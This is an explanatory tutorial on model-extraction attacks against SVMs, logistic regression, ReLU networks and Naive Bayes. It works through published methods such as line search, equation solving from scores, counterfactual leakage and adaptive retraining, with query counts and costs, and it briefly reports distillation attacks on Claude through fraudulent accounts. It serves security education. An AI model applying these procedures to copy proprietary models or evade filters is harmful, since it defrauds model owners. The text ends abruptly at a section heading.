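# Model-stealing attacks on support vector machines, neural networks and Naive Bayes classifiers

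## What model stealing is, and the three kinds of model

Model stealing, or model extraction, means copying a machine-learning model that one can use but cannot look inside. The attacker sends inputs to the model, records its answers, and uses them to build a second model that behaves like the first. A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure sets from examples. The model under attack is the *victim model*, the attacker's copy is the *extracted model*, and a *query* is one input together with the model's answer. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than 100 papers on attacks and defences, lists other terms for the victim, including "oracle", "secret model" and "mentor model", and for the copy, including "surrogate", "knockoff" and "clone".

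Suppose a small lender pays an online service for each prediction of whether a loan applicant will repay. Single predictions are cheap. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reports a minimum price of 50 cents per 1,000 queries at Google, and a range from 10 cents to 5 dollars at BigML, a company whose customers could charge others for using their models. But if the lender can reconstruct the model from a limited number of predictions, every later one is free. Tramèr and colleagues tried this at BigML on a loan-risk model they had trained themselves on public German credit records. Working from a second account, they recovered its decision rules exactly in 1,150 queries, so any customer who expected to need more predictions than that had a financial reason to copy the model. A provider can lose more than one customer's fees, since some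 services recover the cost of training by charging for predictions.

Attackers who want a free copy of a model now work on a far larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three AI laboratories that drew over 16 million exchanges from the company's language model, Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint cybersecurity advisory about this kind of copying by Chinese AI developers.

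Other attackers want a copy to help them carry out another attack. A spammer with a copy of a spam filter can look for messages that the filter will let through, a problem studied in *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005). A copy can also help someone learn about the records used to train the original model. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) calls copying with an economic motive "theft" and copying that prepares another attack "reconnaissance". The attacker needs different things from the copy in each case.

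### The formulas

A *model family* is the general mathematical form of a model before training fixes its parameters. An attacker who knows the family knows which parameters to find, and many model-stealing techniques work by solving for them. The example for each family uses the loan service with two features, an applicant's yearly income $x_1$ and existing debts $x_2$, both in tens of thousands of dollars. Class 1 means "will repay" and class 0 means "will default". The parameter values are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

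**Support vector machines.** A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. In the linear version the boundary is a straight line, or a flat plane when there are more features, and the model is

$$f(x) = \text{sign}(w \cdot x + \beta).$$

Here $w$ holds one weight per feature, $w \cdot x$ is the sum of each feature times its weight, and $\beta$ is a threshold. The sign function gives 0 for a negative number and 1 otherwise. With $w = (1, -2)$ and $\beta = -1$, an applicant who earns 50,000 and owes 10,000 gets $5 - 2 - 1 = 2$, so the model predicts class 1. An applicant who earns 30,000 and owes 20,000 gets $3 - 4 - 1 = -2$, so it predicts class 0. The *decision boundary*, the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes, is the line $x_1 - 2x_2 = 1$. Multiplying all three parameters by the same positive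 number doesn't change any label, so someone who sees only labels can recover the ratios between the parameters but not their absolute sizes.

Straight boundaries suit some data badly. A *kernel* is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, and with its help a support vector machine can draw curved boundaries. The model compares a new input $x$ with stored training examples $x_1, \dots, x_t$ (whole applicants now, where $x_1$ was a single feature before):

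$$f(x) = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} \alpha_i K(x, x_i) + \beta\Big).$$

Training gives most examples a weight $\alpha_i$ of zero. Those with non-zero weight are the *support vectors*, and their weights are positive for class 1 and negative for class 0. Two common kernels are the quadratic kernel, $K(x,x') = (x \cdot x' + 1)^2$, and the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $K(x,x') = e^{-\gamma \|x-x'\|^2}$, where $\gamma$ sets how fast similarity decreases with distance.

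For example, a support vector machine could use an RBF kernel with $\gamma = 0.5$, a support vector at $(4,1)$ with weight 1, another at $(2,2)$ with weight $-1$, and $\beta = -0.3$. An applicant at $(4,2)$ is much closer to the first support vector than to the second and scores about $0.61 - 0.14 - 0.3 = 0.17$, which gives class 1. An applicant at $(9,2)$ has more than twice the income but is far from both support vectors, so both similarities are close to 0 and the score is about $-0.3$, which gives class 0. The model approves only applicants in a bounded region around $(4,1)$, which no linear rule can do.

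The choice of kernel makes a large difference to an attacker. With two features, income ($x_1$) and debt ($x_2$), the quadratic kernel amounts to a linear rule over six fixed terms ($x_1^2$, $x_2^2$, $x_1x_2$, $x_1$, $x_2$ and a constant). The RBF kernel would need infinitely many such terms. With either kernel, the formula contains training records, so extraction can leak them.

**ReLU networks.** A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron in a hidden layer, meaning a layer between input and output, computes a weighted sum of what it receives, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed non-linear function. In a ReLU network that function is the rectified linear unit, $\text{ReLU}(t) = \max(0, t)$, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. With one hidden layer the whole network is

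$$z(x) = A^{(1)}\,\text{ReLU}\big(A^{(0)}x + B^{(0)}\big) + B^{(1)},$$

where the matrices $A^{(0)}$ and $A^{(1)}$ hold the weights and the vectors $B^{(0)}$ and $B^{(1)}$ the biases. A loan model with two hidden neurons might be

$$z = \max(0,\; x_1 - 2x_2) - \max(0,\; x_1 - 4) - 1,$$

with class 1 predicted when $z$ is at least zero. The applicant at $(5,1)$ gets $3 - 1 - 1 = 1$. So does an applicant at $(9,1)$, because the second neuron cancels any benefit from income above 40,000. The function is linear in pieces: where both neurons are active it reduces to $3 - 2x_2$, and it bends along the lines $x_1 = 2x_2$ and $x_1 = 4$, one line for each neuron. When there are several classes, the network computes one such number per class, called a logit, and usually converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The count of unknowns rises quickly. With 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and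 one output, a network has about 100,000 parameters.

**Naive Bayes.** This family works out how probable each class is, given the features, from how common each feature is within each class. Its formula is

$$P(y \mid x_1, x_2) \;\propto\; P(y)\,P(x_1 \mid y)\,P(x_2 \mid y),$$

where the sign $\propto$ means that one computes the right-hand side for each class and then rescales the results to sum to one. The product rests on the independence assumption that gives the method the name "naive": within a class, the value of one feature carries no information about the value of another.

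Suppose both features are now yes-or-no, "high income" and "high debt", and 80% of borrowers repay. Among those who repay, 60% have high income and 20% have high debt. Among those who default, 30% have high income and 60% have high debt. For an applicant with both, the two products are $0.8 \times 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.096$ for repaying and $0.2 \times 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.036$ for defaulting, which gives a 73% probability of repayment.

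The independence assumption is often false; for example, high earners may well borrow more. But it greatly reduces the number of parameters. With two classes and 20 yes-or-no features, the model needs 41 parameters under the assumption and over two million without it. Fewer parameters are easier to learn, for both the owner and an attacker. Taking logarithms turns the product of probabilities into a sum, which is why Lowd and Meek count Naive Bayes among the linear classifiers.

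### What comes back, and what can go in

With *label-only access*, the victim returns only the predicted class. With *score access*, it also returns numbers, such as class probabilities or raw outputs. For the applicant above, the victim would return "will repay" under label-only access and "will repay, 0.727" under score access. A label from a two-class model can answer at most one yes-or-no question about the parameters, while a precise score gives an equation that the parameters must satisfy.

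Jagielski and colleagues distinguish finer grades of output: the label alone, the label with its score, the scores of the few most likely classes, the scores of all classes, and the raw logits. Four of the five commercial and open-source services that Tramèr and colleagues examined returned scores for the models that supported them. The precision of these scores varied from five decimal places at BigML to 16 significant digits at Amazon. Support vector machines compute a number before taking its sign, but that number is not a class probability, and Tramèr and colleagues treated these models as giving only labels.

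Attackers also differ in which inputs they can send. Many attacks assume *arbitrary inputs*: any values for any features, including combinations that no real applicant would have. Services often prevent this by converting raw inputs into features themselves. Amazon's default settings, for instance, sorted each numeric value into one of several bands before passing it to the model. Two incomes in the same band then gave identical answers, and no query could reach a point between bands. Inputs are *restricted* when the attacker can reach only part of the space on which the model's formula operates. Lowd and Meek assumed that attackers could choose features freely but called this an idealization, since a spammer writes an email and may have to guess which features the filter derives from it.

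Some services help the attacker by accepting *incomplete queries*, inputs with one or more features left out. Amazon's service replaced the missing features with zeros. If a linear model's scores are also reported, a query that specifies only income therefore gives an equation whose only unknowns are the income weight and the threshold. At BigML, using incomplete queries cut the number of queries needed to copy the loan-risk model from 1,722 to the 1,150 mentioned above.

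### Three standards for a copy

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish several meanings of "the copy works." Here $f$ is the victim, $\hat f$ is the extracted model and $y$ is the true class of an input $x$.

- *Accuracy* is how often the extracted model gives the correct answer: the probability that $\hat f(x) = y$ on inputs typical of the task.
- *Fidelity* is how often it gives the victim's answer, right or wrong: the probability that $\hat f(x) = f(x)$ on some chosen distribution of inputs.
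- *Functional equivalence* requires $\hat f(x) = f(x)$ for every possible input.

The lender who wants free predictions needs accuracy, and its copy doesn't have to repeat the victim's mistakes. The spammer needs fidelity because the filter's mistakes let spam through.

Queries alone can at best recover a functionally equivalent copy of a ReLU network, because different parameters can produce the same function. In the loan network, multiplying the weights entering the first neuron by ten and dividing the weight leaving it by ten changes no output. Reordering the neurons doesn't either. Computers also round their arithmetic, so in practice the definition needs a tolerance. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, call two models $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if their outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$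 on all but a fraction $\delta$ of the set. When $\delta = 0$, the bound $\varepsilon$ holds for every input in the set.

A copy can be more accurate than the victim model but have low fidelity. Suppose a two-class victim classifies 80 of 100 test inputs correctly and its copy classifies 85 correctly. If they never err on the same input, they disagree on $20 + 15 = 35$ inputs, so the copy's fidelity is only 65%.

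Something similar happens with real networks. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier called ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and then trained a second network of identical design to reproduce the first one's output probabilities. When the second network learned from the original training images alone, it was more accurate than the first on new images, but the two agreed on fewer than 80% of those images. Adding artificial images, labelled with the first network's outputs, raised the agreement and lowered the second network's accuracy. The second network could be more accurate only because it was an imperfect copy, since a perfect one would have had the same accuracy as the first.

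This experiment tested distillation, the training of one network on another's outputs, rather than an attack. The low agreement is more telling because the copier had the original training images, the right architecture and full probabilities, which is more than most attackers can expect. The conflict depends on the victim, though. When Stanton and colleagues copied the combined output of three such networks, which was more accurate than a single network, higher fidelity went with slightly higher accuracy. Translation software offers a looser parallel. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020), the copies sometimes outperformed their victims on text outside the original domain.

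High fidelity can also mislead, because any two good models often agree. Stanton and colleagues consider three separately trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%, although none is a copy of another. As a control, they train another copy in the same way from a different original and check whether the real copy agrees with its own original more than the control does.

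### Test error and uniform error

Nobody can try every input, and even with the weights of two neural networks in hand, deciding whether they are functionally equivalent is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in all cases. Experimenters therefore sample. Tramèr and colleagues use two samples. The *test error* is the share of disagreements on a test set $D$ of realistic inputs, held back from the same data that trained the victim:

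$$R_{\text{test}}(f,\hat f) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} d\big(f(x), \hat f(x)\big),$$

where $d$ is 0 if the two labels match and 1 if they differ. The true class $y$ plays no part in the sum. The *uniform error*, $R_{\text{unif}}$, is the same average over inputs drawn evenly from the whole feature space; 10,000 of them gave stable estimates. Tramèr and colleagues call one minus either error the "extraction accuracy", but both quantities measure fidelity. To compare probabilities instead of labels, they replace $d$ with half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' class probabilities.

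Either the test error or the uniform error can be larger. When the same group copied a neural network with 20 hidden neurons using 1,112 queries, the copy matched it on 98.2% of test inputs and 94.3% of uniform ones. Realistic inputs often lie far from the decision boundary, where a small error in the boundary's position doesn't change their labels. A copy of a spam classifier, this time a decision tree (a series of tests on single features), matched the original on 100% of uniform inputs but only 87.2% of test inputs. Real emails probably occupy a small part of the feature space that random points seldom fall in. A low uniform error would then be of little use to a spammer, who needs the copy to be accurate on real emails.

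### Five questions to ask of an attack

Reported fidelities and query counts mean little without the assumptions behind them, which papers often leave unstated. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and had to infer most of the assumptions from the experiments, because only a small fraction of the papers stated them explicitly. A reader can identify the main assumptions by asking five questions.

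1. *Is the family known?* Methods that solve for parameters need a formula to solve. Without one, the attacker can fit a model from another family to the answers and hope that it comes close.
2. *Is the architecture or kernel known?* For a neural network, the architecture means the number of layers and the number of neurons in each. For a kernel machine, the attacker needs the type of kernel and any constant in it, such as $\gamma$.
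3. *Are the input features known?* A lender may not know that the service also uses an applicant's postcode, or that it sorts incomes into bands. Jagielski and colleagues note that an attacker can usually discover the possible output classes by making queries, whereas the features are harder to infer.
4. *What does the victim return?* The answer may be a label, a rounded probability or a raw output at full precision.
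5. *Can the attacker send any input?* Some attacks need points at chosen positions in the feature space, and fail if the service accepts only realistic inputs or transforms them first.

Three attacks that recover parameters show how much the answers can differ. The middle column describes the method Tramèr and colleagues used on models that output probabilities. This method treats each answer as an equation in the unknown parameters.

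| | Lowd and Meek | Tramèr and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Linear classifier | Logistic regression or neural network | ReLU network |
| Architecture or kernel | None needed | Known | Known |
| Input features | Known | Known, or partly worked out through extra queries | Known |
| Victim returns | Label only | Class probabilities | Raw output, computed in 64-bit arithmetic |
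| Any input allowed | Yes, with one example of each class to start from | Yes in most tests; at Amazon, only through the service's own conversion | Yes |

Lowd and Meek's attack needs only labels because a linear classifier consists of just one weight per feature and a threshold. Carlini and colleagues attack a much more complex family of models and need much more detailed outputs. They expect later work to be able to relax many of their conditions, but they single out the ReLU as fundamental because their method depends on a piecewise linear function.

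## Recovering a linear decision rule from labels or scores

A linear support vector machine and a logistic regression come from different training procedures, but they make predictions in the same way. Each computes the number $w \cdot x + \beta$ and predicts class 1 when that number is positive. Logistic regression also turns the number into a probability,

$$P(\text{class 1} \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + \beta), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

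which exceeds one half exactly when $w \cdot x + \beta$ exceeds zero. An attacker who can locate the decision boundary of one model from its labels can therefore do the same to the other. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, extend this to any model that passes $w \cdot x$ through a monotonic, invertible function and compares the result with a cutoff.

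Many Naive Bayes models also have a linear decision rule. The logarithm of their formula has the form $w \cdot x + \beta$ if each feature's term is linear in that feature, which is always true for binary features.

### Finding the boundary with labels

Lowd and Meek's algorithm for continuous features (yes-or-no features need a different one) starts from one input of each class. It relies on *line search*, in which the attacker repeatedly halves a segment between two differently labelled inputs, each time keeping the half whose ends have different labels, until only a tiny interval around the boundary remains.

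Suppose the loan service now predicts repayment when $2x_1 - x_2$ exceeds 1, with income $x_1$ and debts $x_2$ in tens of thousands of dollars as before. The attacker knows the rule is linear but doesn't know its two weights or its threshold. An applicant at $(5,3)$ gets a positive label, and one at $(0,4)$ gets a negative label.

1. *Find two inputs that differ in one feature and get different labels.* The attacker turns the positive input into the negative one, changing one feature at a time and sending a query after each change. The first change, from $(5,3)$ to $(0,3)$, already makes the label negative. This pair proves that income has a non-zero weight, and the weight must be positive because the higher income got the positive label. The attacker sets it to 1.
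2. *Search to the boundary.* Keeping debts at 3, the attacker tries incomes of 2.5 (positive), 1.25 (negative), 1.875 (negative), 2.1875 (positive) and so on, closing in on 2.
3. *Move one unit away.* The attacker lowers income by 1, from $(2,3)$ to $(1,3)$. Since income has a weight of 1, the new input falls short of the boundary by exactly 1.
4. *Search along each other feature.* From $(1,3)$ the attacker changes only the debts and finds that the label turns positive when they drop below 1. A change of $-2$ made up a shortfall of 1, so the weight of debt is $1/(-2) = -0.5$. With more features, the attacker would go back to $(1,3)$ and repeat the search for each one.

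Substituting the boundary point from the second step gives the threshold, $1 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 3 = 0.5$. The extracted rule is "positive if $x_1 - 0.5x_2$ exceeds 0.5". This is the victim's rule divided by two, so the two rules agree on every input.

The search has to start away from the boundary, because at the boundary the slightest change in a feature can flip the label, which reveals the sign of its weight but not its size. If the score starts one unit below the threshold, changing a feature with weight $w_i$ by $1/w_i$ brings the score to the threshold, so measuring that change reveals the weight.

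Changing a feature with zero weight never changes the label, so the search for its weight would go on forever. Lowd and Meek therefore assume a lower bound $\delta$ on the size of the ratio between any two non-zero weights. Before each search, the attacker adds $1/\delta$ to the feature in one query and subtracts it in another. If both inputs get the same label, the attacker records a weight of zero. With $\delta = 0.1$, the attacker in the loan example would have to submit applicants with debts of 130,000 dollars and minus 70,000 dollars, and only a service that accepts arbitrary inputs would answer the query with negative debt.

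The searches are imprecise, but their errors stay small. If the second step ends within $\varepsilon/4$ of the boundary, the shortfall after the third step lies between 1 and $1 + \varepsilon/4$. If the attacker then locates each crossing to within a factor of $1 + \varepsilon/4$, the combined error is at most a factor of $(1+\varepsilon/4)^2$, which is less than $1+\varepsilon$ for any $\varepsilon$ below 8. By Lowd and Meek's theorem, an attacker who has one positive and one negative input, and knows $\delta$, can find every weight to within a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$ using a polynomial number of queries, meaning a number that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

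The growth is in fact gentle. With $d$ features, the first step takes at most $d$ queries, and each later search takes a number that grows with the logarithm of the precision. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, put the total at

$$O\Big(d \log \frac{1}{a\varepsilon}\Big), \qquad a = \min_i \frac{|w_i|}{\|w\|},$$

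where $a$ is the smallest weight as a fraction of the length of the weight vector. One more decimal digit of precision costs between three and four extra queries per feature, because each query halves the interval. Small weights cost more because their crossings are far away: if debt had a weight of $-0.001$, the attacker would have to change it by 1,000 units to reach the boundary.

With this method, a single false label sends a line search into the wrong half of the segment, and later queries don't correct the mistake. Chandrasekaran and colleagues call this a severe limitation when a service alters some of its answers as a defense.

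Lowd and Meek wanted the weights for evasion. If each unit of change to a feature carries a set penalty and the penalties add up, the disguise with the lowest total penalty changes only the feature with the largest weight relative to its penalty. A spammer who has estimated the weights therefore knows which feature to change. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) extended the theory in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* to classifiers in which one class forms a convex region, meaning a region that contains the straight segment between any two of its points. They also aimed at evasion, and their method finds a disguise with a nearly minimal penalty without copying the boundary.

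### Scores turn the problem into algebra

The weights $(1, -0.5)$ with threshold 0.5 produce the same labels as $(2, -1)$ with threshold 1, so an attacker who sees only labels cannot tell which the model uses. The difference in scale doesn't matter when copying a support vector machine that returns only labels, but it changes the probabilities in a logistic regression. Both models predict that an applicant at $(2,0)$ will repay, but the probability is 95% with the larger parameters and 82% with the smaller ones.

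A returned probability removes the ambiguity. The *log-odds* of a prediction is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two classes. For logistic regression it undoes the function $\sigma$:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{class 1} \mid x)}{P(\text{class 0} \mid x)} = w \cdot x + \beta.$$

Each answer therefore gives a linear equation in the unknown parameters. Suppose the loan service is a logistic regression with $w = (2,-1)$ and $\beta = -1$. It returns probabilities of about 0.269 at $(0,0)$, 0.731 at $(1,0)$ and 0.119 at $(0,1)$. The log-odds are $-1$, $1$ and $-2$, which give the equations $\beta = -1$, $w_1 + \beta = 1$ and $w_2 + \beta = -2$. Solving them gives $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = -1$, so three queries are enough to recover the exact parameters, including their scale.

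A model with $d$ features has $d$ weights and one threshold, so the attacker needs $d+1$ equations. Fewer would leave infinitely many solutions. The equations must also be independent, meaning that none follows from the others. Three applicants with identical debts would not meet this condition, because the attacker could not separate the effect of debt from that of the threshold. Randomly chosen inputs almost always meet it.

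The attacker can choose all these inputs in advance and send them in one batch, whereas each step of a line search depends on the previous answer. The number of queries does not depend on the size of the training set, so, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, someone could have a service train a model on a huge data set and then extract it with only $d+1$ predictions.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on logistic regressions trained on six two-class data sets with between 2 and 112 features. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the original models on every test input and every uniformly drawn input, and their probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion. At Google's prices, each extraction would have cost less than 10 cents. The researchers had trained all the original models themselves, but the algebra is the same whoever trained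 the model. The attack depends on precise scores because rounding makes each equation slightly wrong.

Some services also explain their predictions, and an explanation can reveal more than a score. A *counterfactual explanation* gives a rejected applicant the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. Under the rule "positive if $2x_1 - x_2$ exceeds 1", the boundary point nearest to an applicant at $(1,3)$ is $(1.8, 2.6)$, so the change would be earning 8,000 dollars more and owing 4,000 dollars less. The shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, so the change $(0.8, -0.4)$ is proportional to the weights $(1, -0.5)$. Applying these weights to the boundary point gives the threshold, $1.8 - 0.5 \times 2.6 = 0.5$.

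Otto and colleagues prove that a single exact counterfactual is enough if the service measures distance with a differentiable function, such as straight-line distance. If the service instead adds up the absolute changes in each feature, the smallest change may alter only one feature. In this example, the smallest change would be to raise income by 10,000 dollars, so an attacker would learn that income has a larger weight than debt, but not what debt's weight is. Their upper bound for such distances is $d+1$ counterfactuals.

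Gradient explanations report how strongly the output responds to each feature. The gradient of $w \cdot x + \beta$ is $w$ at every input, and *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, notes that one gradient explanation identifies the weight vector of a linear model.

### Retraining on labels

A provider could respond to equation solving by returning only labels. Tramèr and colleagues measured how much this would help by comparing Lowd and Meek's algorithm with *retraining*, in which the attacker fits a new model to the victim's answers instead of solving for its parameters. They tried three ways of choosing the queries.

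- *Uniform retraining* draws inputs at random from the whole feature space.
- *Line-search retraining* uses line searches to find inputs close to the victim's boundary, then trains on them. It borrows Lowd and Meek's searches but doesn't require a linear victim.
- *Adaptive retraining* works in rounds. The attacker trains a first copy on uniform queries, picks new inputs along that copy's own boundary, where the copy is least certain, asks the victim to label them, and trains again.

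An input near the boundary is more likely to correct the copy than a random input deep inside one class, where the copy's prediction is usually already right. Accordingly, on the same six data sets, both methods that searched for the boundary did clearly better than uniform retraining, and adaptive retraining did best of the three. Adaptive retraining also beat Lowd and Meek's algorithm when queries were scarce, but that algorithm became the most efficient once the attacker had enough queries for a line search along every feature.

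The search reached that point after about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most, or roughly 50 queries per parameter. Adaptive retraining needed an average of 827 queries to produce a copy that agreed with the victim on over 99% of tested inputs. A lender who wants free predictions might accept that copy, but an attacker who wants the weights themselves has reason to pay for the longer search. Withholding the scores multiplied the number of queries by 20 to 50, but it didn't make copying models this small expensive. At Google's minimum price, 827 queries cost about 41 cents and 2,050 cost just over a dollar.

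Adaptive retraining has another advantage when the service converts raw inputs into features itself, for example by turning a category such as type of employment into several yes-or-no features. The attacker then can't vary those features freely, so Lowd and Meek's line searches no longer work, but Tramèr and colleagues saw no major difference in the performance of adaptive retraining.

Later work further reduced the number of queries needed for label-only extraction. Chandrasekaran and colleagues observed that model extraction closely resembles *active learning*, in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. They used an existing active-learning algorithm that keeps track of all the linear rules consistent with the answers so far and constructs each query to shrink that set quickly. Its query count grows as $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ and does not increase when weights are small.

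They measured success by the distance between the victim's and the copy's weight vectors, each scaled to length 1. On a data set of handwritten digits with 64 features, their algorithm reached a distance of at most 0.0001 after 900 queries, which would cost 9 cents at Amazon's prices. Lowd and Meek's algorithm used 1,879 queries on the same data and ended at a distance of 0.665, which corresponds to a boundary tilted by about 39 degrees. The difference in efficiency is large, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because Lowd and Meek didn't design their algorithm to minimise this distance, and their theorem shows that an attacker can get more precision by making more queries.

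Each label carries at most one bit of information. Fixing the scale of the 64 weights leaves 63 free numbers, and determining each to one part in 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits. By this rough count, any label-only method needs at least about 840 queries to work reliably, so 900 is close to the minimum.

All these savings depend on choosing the queries. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (2026) examines an attacker who can't choose them and instead trains a logistic regression on the labels of randomly drawn inputs. On six of seven data sets, the share of inputs on which the copy and the victim disagreed fell in proportion to the number of queries raised to a power between $-0.32$ and $-0.80$, with most results close to the predicted $-0.5$. At the predicted rate, halving the error takes four times as many queries, whereas an attacker using line searches can halve it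 with one more query per feature.

Even labelled inputs that the attacker didn't choose can determine the labels of other inputs. If $(5,3)$ is positive and $(0,3)$ is negative, a linear rule must also label $(10,3)$ positive, because the score rises from $(0,3)$ to $(5,3)$ and keeps rising in that direction. Otto and colleagues describe the full set of inputs whose labels follow from a given list of answers, and show that a standard linear optimisation can check whether a new input belongs to it. An attacker can use this test to avoid querying for labels that earlier answers already imply.

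### More than two classes

Logistic regression extends to $c$ classes by giving each class its own weights $w_i$ and threshold $\beta_i$. The *softmax* version converts the $c$ scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P(\text{class } i \mid x) = \frac{e^{w_i \cdot x + \beta_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{w_j \cdot x + \beta_j}}.$$

Another version, *one-vs-rest*, trains a separate two-class model for each class and then rescales their probabilities. Both versions have $c(d+1)$ parameters, and each query returns $c$ probabilities.

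The equations are no longer linear in the parameters, so Tramèr and colleagues solved them numerically. To find parameters that reproduce all the returned probabilities, they minimised the same kind of loss function that ordinary training uses. Adding a small penalty on large weights gives this function a single minimum, so the search can't get stuck in a wrong solution. An attacker can therefore adapt standard training software by giving it the victim's probabilities instead of true classes.

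One victim model, with 530 parameters, predicted which of five racial categories a person in US census records belonged to. With 265 queries, the softmax copy matched its victim on 99.96% of test inputs and the one-vs-rest copy on 99.98%. With 530 queries, both copies matched on every test input. Across all the multiclass data sets, one query per parameter was enough for perfect agreement on labels, an average of 260 queries and 650 for the largest model.

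The softmax formula actually permits a cheaper attack when the scores are precise. Dividing the probability of one class by that of another cancels the common denominator, and the logarithm of the ratio is linear again:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{class } i \mid x)}{P(\text{class } j \mid x)} = (w_i - w_j) \cdot x + (\beta_i - \beta_j).$$

In principle, $d+1$ queries therefore determine all the differences between the classes' parameters, and the probabilities depend only on these differences. The census model would need 106 queries. This shortcut doesn't work for one-vs-rest models, whose probabilities don't have this form, but the numerical method works for both types of model.

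Tramèr and colleagues also attacked a much larger softmax model, a face recogniser for 40 people with 412,160 parameters. With 41,216 queries, a tenth of the number of parameters, they obtained a copy whose probabilities differed from the victim's by around 0.001. They then used the copy to reconstruct each person's face by searching for the image it assigned the highest probability of being that person. The reconstructed faces looked identical to those obtained using the victim's real parameters. Reconstructing all 40 faces by querying the victim directly would have taken about 800,000 queries, roughly 20 times as many as making the copy.

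Multiclass models are much harder to copy from labels alone. Lowd and Meek's algorithm doesn't apply, because the boundary consists of several flat pieces between different pairs of classes, and a search along one feature may run into a third class. More of the parameters are also unrecoverable. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) points out that multiplying all the class scores by the same positive number, or adding the same affine function (a weighted sum of the features plus a constant) to all of them, leaves every label unchanged. An attacker who sees only labels also can't tell a softmax model from a one-vs-rest model, since both predict the class with the highest score.

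Retraining still works in this setting, but it takes many more queries. Adaptive retraining was again the best strategy. Line-search retraining did no better than uniform retraining, possibly because the attacker had to divide the searches among several boundaries. At 100 queries per parameter, Tramèr and colleagues' copies agreed with the target models on more than 99.9% of inputs. This took 26,000 queries on average and 65,000 for the largest model, about 100 times as many as equation solving. The average attack would cost $13 at Google's minimum price, which could still be worthwhile for someone trying to evade an intrusion detector.

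### Margins and fitted probabilities

A plain support vector machine returns only the sign of the *margin* (the name used here for $w \cdot x + \beta$) and no probability, so an attacker has to use the label-only methods. The same algebra shows what the attacker would gain if a service returned more than the sign.

If the service returns the margin, each answer gives a linear equation in $w$ and $\beta$. Margins of $-1$, $1$ and $-2$ at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ give $w = (2,-1)$ and $\beta = -1$, as the log-odds did. Some services might divide the margin by the length of $w$, so that it measures the distance to the boundary. The attacker then recovers $w$ and $\beta$ divided by that length, which describe the same boundary.

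Many applications need a probability, and Platt (1999) proposed a way to get one from a support vector machine. After training the machine, one fits a second function that converts its margin $m$ into a probability:

$$P(\text{class 1} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{Am+B}}.$$

The fitting procedure chooses $A$ and $B$ from data, and $A$ is normally negative so that larger margins give higher probabilities. For a linear machine the log-odds are

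$$-(Am + B) = (-A)\,w \cdot x - (A\beta + B),$$

which is again linear in $x$. With $d+1$ queries an attacker can copy the probabilities exactly and learn the weights up to the positive factor $-A$. The threshold is less straightforward because $B$ is mixed into it.

Suppose $A = -1.5$ and $B = 0.3$ for the loan model. The log-odds at the three usual points are $-1.8$, $1.2$ and $-3.3$, so the attacker obtains the weights $(3, -1.5)$ and the constant $-1.8$. Dividing by 3 gives the correct weight ratio, $(1, -0.5)$, but a threshold of 0.6 instead of the machine's 0.5, because the fitted probability need not equal one half where the margin is zero. If the service takes its labels from the sign of the margin, it will approve some applicants whose probability it puts slightly below 50%, and a copy built from the probabilities alone will reject them. The attacker can correct this with one line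 search on the labels, because the direction of the boundary is already known and a single point on it fixes the threshold.

Support vector regression, a related method that predicts a quantity instead of a class, normally outputs a number like the margin. Reith, Schneider and Tkachenko (2019), in *Efficiently Stealing your Machine Learning Models*, extracted such models even when cryptography protected them. One target was an indoor-localisation system that computed a user's position on encrypted data, so that neither party could see the other's secrets. The user still had to receive the answers, and they used these to extract a highly accurate copy with 854 queries. They estimated that the attack would cost 9 cents on Amazon's platform and take seven minutes over the internet.

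## Naive Bayes classifiers

A Naive Bayes model with only binary features has a linear decision rule, so an attacker who can see its scores can copy its predictions by solving linear equations. The model has more parameters than the rule, and whether an attacker can recover all of them depends on whether the service accepts queries with missing features. Label-only attacks are harder than on models with continuous features, because binary features have no intermediate values for a line search to test.

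### The log-odds are linear

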